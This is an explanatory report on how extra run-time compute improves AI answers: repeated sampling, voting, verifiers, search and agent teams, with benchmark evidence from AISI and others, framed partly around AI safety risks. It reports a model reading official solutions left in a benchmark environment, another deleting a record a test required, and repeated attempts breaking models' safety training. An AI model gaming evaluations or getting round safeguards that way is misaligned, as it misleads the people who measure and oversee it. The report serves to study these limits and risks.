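A developer needn't turn customers away to run a burst, because much of its compute doesn't serve them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users. Most research compute doesn't go to the big training runs that produce new models. Denain and Wu put those runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at another, MiniMax. The rest goes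 to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. A developer could pause the experiments for a night, run a burst on about half its fleet and resume in the morning, and outsiders might not notice.

Companies do move chips between these uses, but in the known case the chips went from research to serving users. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) reports that when users flooded ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division to meet the demand and delayed new features. Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026. When demand is that high, anyone at the company who wants a burst has to argue against others who want the same chips. A vague hope that the model will have a great idea is a weak argument, and a single night on a famous mathematical problem is easier to justify.

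### A sudden hundredfold leap

In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant described a jump that would need new hardware. A company spends $10 billion training an AI that turns out to have human-level ability. Impressed, the company borrows $1 trillion and repeats the same training at 100 times the scale. The new AI is superintelligent and kills everyone, with no period of self-improvement in between. The participant thought the assumptions were unlikely but not absurd, and doubted that a real company would behave this way.

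The most detailed reply was about construction. The quoted price of a training run covers a few months' use of the machines, which cost about 15 times as much to build. Judging by Colossus and Abilene, the buildings, power connections and cooling take about nine months, and installing the chips takes another two or three. The company couldn't rent what it needed either. The world has many more AI chips than any one training system uses, but not 100 times more.

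According to Epoch AI, AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, when the largest site had the equivalent of 470,000. A company that seized all of these chips would have had 34 times as much compute as the largest site and about nine times as much as OpenAI already used. World supply has since grown roughly threefold a year, but the largest sites have grown about as fast.

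A company can considerably increase the compute for one training run without new chips, because final runs use only a small part of its compute. If research gets half of all compute and final runs get a tenth of that, final runs use 5% of the total. Cancelling everything else would allow a run 20 times larger, but the company would lose its income and have to stop all its other research.

Another participant objected that algorithms would improve first, because developers work on them constantly and increasingly have AI to help. In that case, the danger would be self-improvement on the hardware a company already has. The participant who made the construction argument was more worried that somebody would find a way to make a single AI smarter using all the world's existing chips, despite the slow connections between their many locations. Reinforcement learning seemed to be a step in that direction,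 but nobody had shown that it would work at such a scale.

Run-time compute avoids most of the construction problem. Giving one task 100 times its usual million tokens takes 100 million tokens, which a million chips could produce in two seconds if the work divided perfectly. Generating them in a single sequential chain, at 100 tokens per second, would take eleven and a half days.

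## How extra compute at run time becomes better answers

Extra tokens improve an answer only if the system can use them. Developers have four main methods: letting the model reason longer in a single chain, running many separate attempts and choosing one, searching through partial solutions, and dividing the work among several agents.

### A longer chain of reasoning

A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can't finish a long calculation in one step. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them for later tokens, much as a person does long division on paper. Writing out more steps also gives it room to find a mistake, go back and try something else.

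The model has to learn to use the extra compute. Asking a language model to correct its own mistakes worked badly in early experiments, so Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained Google's PaLM 2 on examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. The trained model kept improving beyond the fourth revision, in chains of up to 64. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, probably because its training examples had never included a correct answer to revise. The researchers therefore had to add a step that picked the best answer from the whole chain.

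Newer models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and their chains of reasoning have quickly grown longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI says in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that the company's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and its mathematical olympiad model for hours. Models with extra software around them now work for days or weeks.

Using more tokens doesn't always improve a model's answers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on eight kinds of task and found that an unusually long answer was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026)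 cites an experiment in which models that were forced to reason past their natural stopping point gave more scattered and less accurate answers.

A chain also takes time, which is scarce in an overnight burst. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one chain of up to 8,192 tokens with a vote among several shorter ones. The single chain made better use of its tokens, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. That speedup helps a user who is waiting for an answer, but it is tiny compared with the number of chips in a burst, and suggests that parallel attempts can replace only a little of a chain's length.

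### Many separate attempts

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give a 99% chance. A thousand attempts produce one success on average, but some sets of a thousand produce two or three and others none.

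An overnight burst on the largest site could make 2.9 million attempts of a million tokens each. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the burst has a 94% chance of at least one success, but if the chance per attempt is one in a billion, that falls to 0.3%. Repeated attempts can therefore produce answers that a system would very rarely reach in a single attempt, but only if it already had some small chance of producing them.

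In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had several models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Making more attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

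Some of the weakest models gained the most. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million weights, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems when given one attempt at each, and 57% when given 10,000. But no model in the Pythia family solved any of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training data contained too little code.

The calculation with p = 0.001 assumes that p is known. In practice, a developer might think there's an even chance that the model can use the trick a problem needs. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.002, and if it can't, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but 5,000 attempts now give a 50% chance of success instead of 99%. From the developer's point of view, the attempts aren't independent, because each failure makes it more likely that the model can't use the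 trick and that the next attempt will fail.

Random sampling doesn't remove a model's blind spots. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed five sessions in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model's success rate on any one problem barely changed between sessions, so the attempts behaved almost exactly like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. If a model lacks an idea the problem requires, its chance of success on each attempt is close to zero, and more attempts won't change that chance. Adding other models helps less than their number suggests. Bay and Yearick cite a panel of nine different models whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent voters.

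### Why the curve looks smooth

Each task has a fairly sharp threshold at about 1/p attempts. Tests of many tasks nevertheless tend to show a smooth rise, because the thresholds are in different places. Take six tasks whose chances per attempt are one in ten, one in a hundred, and so on down to one in a million. The formula gives the expected number of solved tasks:

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved, out of six |
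|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 4.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.63 |

The improvement from extra attempts is almost a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis multiplies the number of attempts by ten at each step. Each equal gain therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last, even though the line looks like steady progress. Forethought argues in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that much of the excitement about run-time compute came from people misreading charts of this type.

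*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this explanation with data from Brown and colleagues and from repeated attempts to get around models' safety training. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems fell much more slowly, as a power law, because a few very hard problems remained unsolved after many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears only if enough problems have success rates close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such hard cases. Attackers broke its safeguards on every prompt within the available attempts, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

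A benchmark score can rise smoothly with the number of attempts even when success on one problem comes abruptly. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 1% chance of solving it and 100,000 attempts give 63%. The curve also can't be safely extrapolated beyond the number of attempts already made, because further gains depend on problems whose success rates are still too low to measure.

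### Recognising the right answer

If one of a thousand attempts succeeds, the user needs a verifier to tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, and a test suite can check a program, but most questions have no comparable verifier.

The most common substitute is a vote, in which the system makes many attempts and returns the answer that comes up most often. In an example from Noam Brown's slides, voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems. But adding more attempts stopped helping before the total reached 100.

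Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost always be wrong. If the errors were instead spread over many different answers, the right answer would almost always win. Bay and Yearick measured both effects. The small model produced a right answer somewhere among its 256 attempts on 88% of problems, but the vote picked one on only 45%, and the vote's accuracy barely improved after 64 attempts. On more than half of the problems where the vote would succeed, the model was right less than half the time, and the right answer won only because the errors were scattered.

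Brown and colleagues found the same gap with many more attempts. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of mathematics problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method for choosing an answer without a verifier improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Neither voting nor a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, could find the correct answers when they were rare.

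On hard questions, a vote among several attempts often does worse than a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared votes among 64 attempts with single attempts by small models on graduate-level science questions. For the two models whose figures Althoubi quotes, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions. Neither agreement among a few attempts nor the model's uncertainty about its next token could identify those questions in advance. Over a whole benchmark, adding attempts to the vote can first raise accuracy and then lower it, because the vote settles quickly on the right answer to easy questions and more slowly on the wrong answer to some hard ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also reports this rise and fall.

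Long reasoning doesn't remove this problem. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems where the pattern of errors could decide a vote, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

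An imperfect verifier limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem, and the test suite wrongly accepts one in 1,000 bad solutions. After 5,000 attempts, the system will almost certainly have found a solution that passes, but that solution is as likely to be wrong as right. More attempts don't improve those odds, because they add correct and incorrect accepted solutions at the same rate. To be 99% sure that an accepted solution is correct, the user needs a test suite that accepts only about one bad solution in 100,000, and harder problems require an even lower error rate.

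Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit on two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests. When they penalized wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed the tests, so extra attempts couldn't raise them to the level of a sufficiently strong model. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic marking accepted some faulty solutions however many attempts the model made, and more of them on harder problems.

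Formal mathematics is unusually well suited to a burst of compute because a proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, although people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. No such checker exists for a plan to deceive a stranger. A system could write millions of plans, but it would have to choose among them using its own judgment, which has blind spots.

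### Searching through partial solutions

Checking only finished answers wastes a lot of work. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one complete attempt in 1,024 succeeds on average. A system that always writes out all ten steps will therefore write about 10,000 steps before it succeeds. If it could check each step and retry only the bad ones, it would need to write about 20 steps.

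Tree search is meant to achieve some of this saving. The system proposes several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the most promising and drops the rest. Game programs such as AlphaGo Zero choose moves in a similar way. For language models, the scores usually come from another model trained to estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

Snell and colleagues tested two forms of this on mathematics problems. In beam search, the system keeps the best partial solutions after every step. Lookahead search also writes a few steps ahead before scoring each option. With small budgets, beam search clearly beat choosing among complete attempts. As the budget approached 256 attempts, this advantage shrank and often reversed. Lookahead search, the most elaborate method, generally did worst with the same compute.

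Snell and colleagues found that more beam search lowered accuracy on easy problems, probably because a thorough search finds solutions that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Some of the top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Beam search helped on fairly hard problems, where the model needed guidance to reach a right answer at all, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Choosing the method according to a problem's difficulty matched the results of simple repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute used to estimate difficulty.

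Even with a perfect scorer, the number of possibilities grows quickly. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, a thousandfold increase in compute lets an exhaustive search look only two moves further ahead. A burst 2.9 million times the ordinary budget would add between four and five moves. A commenter on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* similarly argues that if more search were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. The commenter thinks search brings an immediate improvement, but the gains then level off sharply, and after that only a better model can direct the search to the right places.

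### How far run-time compute can replace training

Better training and longer searching can both improve results, so researchers have tried to measure how much of one can replace the other. The cleanest early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid of hexagons. Jones (2021) trained Hex-playing programs with different amounts of compute and varied how much they searched before each move. Programs trained with a tenth of the compute played equally well when they searched about 15 times as much.

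Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, from 2023, extended these experiments and added results from language models. In Hex, weak players needed about 40 times more search to replace a tenfold increase in training. Close to perfect play, however, more training was a poor substitute for search, because even a large network couldn't play perfectly without looking ahead. As search increased, playing strength followed an S-curve, with little gain at either end.

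More recently, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared published results of many models. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the leading models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with ten times as much compute used 111,300. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14.

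| Source and task | Extra run-time compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 10 times |
| Epoch AI, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Epoch AI, tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Epoch AI, tasks with cheap checking | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14 times | 10 times |

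The striking agreement between Hex and the science questions may be partly luck. Ruiloba Portilla compared models that also differed in design and training data, so the factor of 14 doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Forethought's rule of thumb, that ten times more run-time compute is worth five times more training, would put the figure at 27.

All of these rates hold only over a limited range. Epoch AI expected even combinations of methods to save at most a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, except possibly where answers are easy to check. Its large figures for that case came mainly from programming problems, and it had low confidence in them because it had extended the curve to twice the range of the data. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every half-year period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened.

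The exchange rate also tends to get worse on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On some easier benchmarks, the smaller model gained more.

Snell and colleagues put the question in terms of a fixed total budget. They compared a small model with one about 14 times larger, trained on the same data. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much per token. If D is the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the larger model will generate over its lifetime, the small model can use

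14 + 39 × D/T

times as many tokens per question for the same total. For a heavily used model with T = 22D, that is about 16 times as many. If T is only 0.16D, it is about 258 times as many. The small model came out ahead on easy and medium questions, especially when T was small. On the hardest questions, the larger model was usually the better investment.

A burst on a single question is an extreme case of small T, so its value depends on whether the model can still improve with the extra tokens. Models showed the least sign of improving on the hardest questions. The forum commenter prefers Jones's results as a guide because Snell and colleagues used fixed models and looked at average performance. That criticism is a little unfair, since Snell and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty, and their results on the hardest fifth support the commenter's view.

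Comparisons of old and new models can make repeated attempts look better than they are. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given five attempts and a perfect verifier, solved 74.2% of GPQA questions, only 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's average on a single attempt. But these questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. On logic puzzles, where guessing helps much less, GPT-4o rose from 13% to 35% with five attempts, while the best reasoning model averaged 96% with one. With up to 50 times more calls, conventional models came close to reasoning models on some tasks but remained far behind on others.

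### Agents that divide the work

In a team of agents, a lead agent splits a task into parts, gives them to other agents, reads their reports and decides what to do next. Unlike repeated attempts, this can produce a result too large for any one agent. It works best when each agent can do its part without knowing much about the other parts, and when somebody can check each part separately.

The biological search was well suited to this because it divided a lot of data among about 950 copies of Claude. The copies used 210 million tokens in total, or about 221,000 each, which is much less than a long task of a million tokens. The project's size is therefore little evidence of how well 950 copies could work on one difficult argument.

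Noam Brown presents teams of agents as a way around the slowness of a single chain of reasoning. He notes that parallel methods give quicker answers but use compute less efficiently. He predicts that future systems will include billions of lasting agents that specialise and share knowledge as people do. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested a simpler method in their experiments with repeated attempts. They kept every attempt separate, and suggested letting later attempts learn from earlier ones as a possible improvement.

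Good feedback can make a large difference. Balachandran and colleagues let models try again after comments from a critic that knew the right answer but didn't reveal it, and all the models improved considerably. A team working on an unsolved problem has no such critic, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what feedback can do than to a forecast.

Dividing a task also adds ways to fail. If a project has 100 parts, each agent gets its part right 99% of the time and nobody checks the parts, the whole project is right 37% of the time. If each part can be checked reliably, the agents can redo the ones that fail with little extra compute. Otherwise, a mistake in one part can spread to every part that depends on it, and the lead agent may be unable to identify which part to redo.

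The other loss is in communication. If 200,000 ordinary agents wrote as many tokens in a night as Sable produces vectors, a lead agent that could read a million tokens would see less than a millionth of the team's work. With 25 reports to each reader, summaries of the rest would have to pass through four levels of readers, who would decide at each level what to leave out. Important ideas often look unpromising at first, so summaries can easily omit them.

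More direct sharing could reduce this loss, and some mixture of separate and connected work seems to help. With 128 attempts available, Snell and colleagues got the best results on easy problems from a single sequence of revisions, and on hard problems from several sequences run in parallel. However, no ideas passed between the sequences, and 128 attempts is far below the scale of 200,000 connected minds.

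The formula for repeated attempts gives a baseline for judging the benefit of connecting copies. If one copy has a 1-in-100,000 chance of solving a problem in a night, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 200,000 copies will solve it without any communication between them. Sable's parallel scaling law would add something new only if connected copies could solve problems that a single copy would almost certainly never solve, however often it tried.

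## How much extra compute improves present models

AISI has measured large gains from extra compute on hacking tasks. When it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% time horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. It grew about sevenfold with twenty times as many tokens, or about 1.6 times for each doubling of the budget.

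The 14-hour figure goes beyond the data, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Two of the strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only two hours at the same budget, unless they also failed a fair number of shorter tasks. The evidence is better for a less extreme case, in which one recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours, because both lengths are well within the suite's range.

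Models needed a budget of more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's 71 hacking tasks, or about six tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

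AISI also reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software tasks by about 25%, and that a similar increase in tokens raised scores on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. It doesn't say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. The detailed results, published in June in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), show that the 22% must be relative. On a set of mathematics problems, the average score rose by 11.7 points to about 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. The 25% for software is probably relative too. If so, a model that scored 53% with 1 million tokens would score about 66% with 10 million.

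### Five benchmarks under the same rules

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on every task. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit any number of answers. In half of the runs, the software told it whether each answer was right, and in the other half, only that the answer had been saved.

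The table shows the average gain when the token budget rises from the largest that other testers typically use to the largest in this study. Because some of these ranges are much wider than others, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
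| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks almost flat in the third column only because testers already give models several million tokens for it. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The rate for FrontierMath is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, and some newer models may have seen them in training.

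McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success from the moment the model first submits a right answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so their curves can't fall. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, and lowered them most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The published curves therefore show what a user who recognises a right answer on sight could get.

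Many runs also ended long before the tokens ran out. To avoid waste, the software stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of the runs with feedback never succeeded, and nearly all of these stopped for that reason. Only 0.3% of runs used the full 30 million tokens. A larger budget would not have helped the runs that stopped for repetition unless the model could generate a new approach.

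McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Average scores rose on every benchmark, by 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2.8 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An overnight burst consists mostly of parallel runs, so this trend reduces the benefit of a burst.

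### Whether newer models gain more

AISI's trend line for the best models' time horizon over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million, so each doubling of the horizon takes about five-eighths as long. Testing only with the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both how good the models are and how fast they are improving.

Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens on some benchmarks but not others. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's release date with how many points it gained per tenfold increase in tokens, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every newer model gains more than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on hacking tasks and 0.6 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but only 0.2 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Most benchmarks had six models, so the middle values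 are weak evidence.

Results on AISI's simulated 32-step network attack show why a newer model can also gain less from extra compute. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that some models completed up to 59% more steps with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues looked at a partly newer set of five models and found that two had levelled off. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, couldn't get further, while the newest, Mythos Preview, already completed most of the attack and had little left to gain.

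### The o3 result of December 2024

An earlier measurement did a lot to convince people that run-time compute mattered. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% within the usual cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The lower-compute setting used six samples per puzzle and the higher-compute setting used 1,024, so nearly all the extra compute went into parallel attempts. The gain of 11.8 points is about 1.6 points per doubling of compute.

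People were surprised by the jump from earlier models' scores to o3's 75.7% at the low-compute setting. That jump doesn't measure the effect of run-time compute, because OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on the public ARC-AGI training puzzles. The effect of run-time compute is the further 11.8 points that o3 gained when it used 172 times as much. This is a modest gain for that much compute, although o3 could have gained at most 24.3 points.

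OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one that scored 87.5%. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, it scored below 3%. Because the model changed as well as the compute, the drop from 87.5% to 53% can't be attributed to reduced compute alone.

In the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program for one puzzle, then repeatedly checks how well it works and revises it. People working on these puzzles thus moved from drawing more samples towards using earlier attempts to improve later ones.

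### When more compute doesn't help

Performance plateaued most clearly on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked medical knowledge, that the marking may have been too crude to register improvements, or that the set-up didn't suit the task.

HealthBench scores seemed to rise from 50% to 78% when the compute budget went to ten separate runs and any success counted. Marking errors may explain part of this rise. On a scale that runs up to 1, the marking model scored about 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high and about 18% at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten scores, because choosing the best favours answers that the marker overrated.

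On tasks where models already do well, higher reasoning effort can appear to do harm. Many companies let users choose this setting, which influences how long a model thinks and how many steps it takes. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and found that they often failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On TerminalBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks at extra-high effort that it had solved at high effort, and solved five that it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

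An eight-to-five split isn't good evidence that the extra effort made the model worse, because a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time if the two settings were equally good. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and when they analysed four runs per task on another benchmark, reversals were about as frequent as chance would produce. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found the same instability in a smaller experiment, which repeated ten tasks that one effort setting had solved and another had failed. Both settings solved six of them the second time.

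Some individual failures have an identifiable cause. In one TerminalBench task, the model had to remove secrets from a software project. At maximum effort, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 checked its work more thoroughly but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required. At lower effort, it left the history alone and passed. In the experiments on coding agents, all six runs that hit the time limit were at high or extra-high effort.

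Sun and colleagues also found that some of the gains may be unreliable, because the original SWE-Bench Pro environment contains each project's later history, including the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. AISI's 25% gain on software tasks includes SWE-Bench Pro, so part of that gain could also come from reading official solutions if AISI's environment left the history in place.

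*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benefit of extra attempts depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Five cheap models worked on 100 programming problems each. Making two attempts and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples gained 31 correct answers and lost none. Making three attempts and letting the same model judge them gained 18 and lost 61, a net loss of 8.6 points. Many of those losses occurred only because the judge often failed to return a usable choice, and keeping the first attempt in those cases turned the net loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Even then, choosing by the public examples produced more correct answers from the same attempts, at a lower cost.

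Picking stocks is a harder case because nobody can check the answer until later. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three small models rank 100 American shares on 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated fund bought the ten highest-ranked shares and bet against the ten lowest. None of nine comparisons between low reasoning effort and little or no reasoning established a worthwhile gain from the additional reasoning after trading costs. In one repeated test, low reasoning effort reduced returns by 0.09 percentage points per day.

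These results could have missed a worthwhile gain. The smallest gain that Chen and Wang considered worthwhile was 0.0025 percentage points per day, and daily returns vary so much that an effect that small could easily go undetected in a year of data. Only one of the models was run above low effort. Still, there is a plausible reason to expect little improvement. If the news and price data contain almost no information about next week's returns, no amount of thinking can produce a good forecast from them.

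### What the successful cases have in common

In most of the successful cases, the model can find out during the run whether it is making progress. A hacking agent can see whether an attack worked, and a coding agent can run its code. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared two methods on 15 hard programming tasks, using the same model and token budgets. One method chose the best of several separate attempts, and the other wrote code, ran it and fixed the errors in a loop. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% of the tasks and the loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved about 78% and the loop solved 93%. With 20,000 tokens, the loop solved nearly all of them. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because the loop needs some tokens before it can use the results of running its code, and it keeps improving after that.

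Without useful feedback, a model can spend most of a long run repeating itself. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) looked at 27 combinations of models, methods and benchmarks in which a model repeatedly revised its work. On average, 54% of the runs got stuck around one kind of answer within four rounds. Methods that helped the model move on to other kinds of answers let it reach answers it didn't find in separate attempts.

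In McFadyen and colleagues' study, feedback from a correct grader helped models most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting answers there added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. The difference was much smaller on TerminalBench, probably because the command line already gives a model most of the feedback it needs.

Checking matters more as tasks get longer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of a DeepSeek model on simple puzzles of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. The chance of a right answer fell exponentially as the list grew. Larger models could handle longer lists, but doubling the number of weights multiplied the manageable length by only about 1.6. This comparison of model sizes doesn't measure the effect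 of giving the same model more compute.

Leaving aside lucky guesses, the largest model's chance of success halves with about every 250 numbers added to the list. Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore makes up for only about 250 more numbers. If the system can check its running total as it goes, the work grows only roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Such checking is probably why the time horizon on hacking tasks grew by a constant factor with each doubling of the budget, instead of by a constant number of minutes.

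Compute can't easily replace missing knowledge either. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that scores on competition mathematics kept improving at very high effort, while scores on a broad test that relies more on recall improved little for the tokens used. A model that never learned a drug's side effects can't work them out by thinking longer, though it might look them up with a search engine.

A flat curve can also mean that the test is too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tried five effort levels on two large programming tasks and got the same score every time. One task seemed to leave room for improvement because the model passed only 29 of 31 checks. But both failures were caused by mistakes in the checks, and the model had already done everything right at the lowest effort level.

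### Longer tasks or more effort per task

A system can use more compute because it is doing a larger task or because it is doing more work on the same task. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people often confuse the two. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he compares an AI's cost with what a human would cost for the same task. If an AI uses ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, its cost as a share of the human cost stays the same. Greenblatt would reserve the term "inference scaling" for cases where that share rises.

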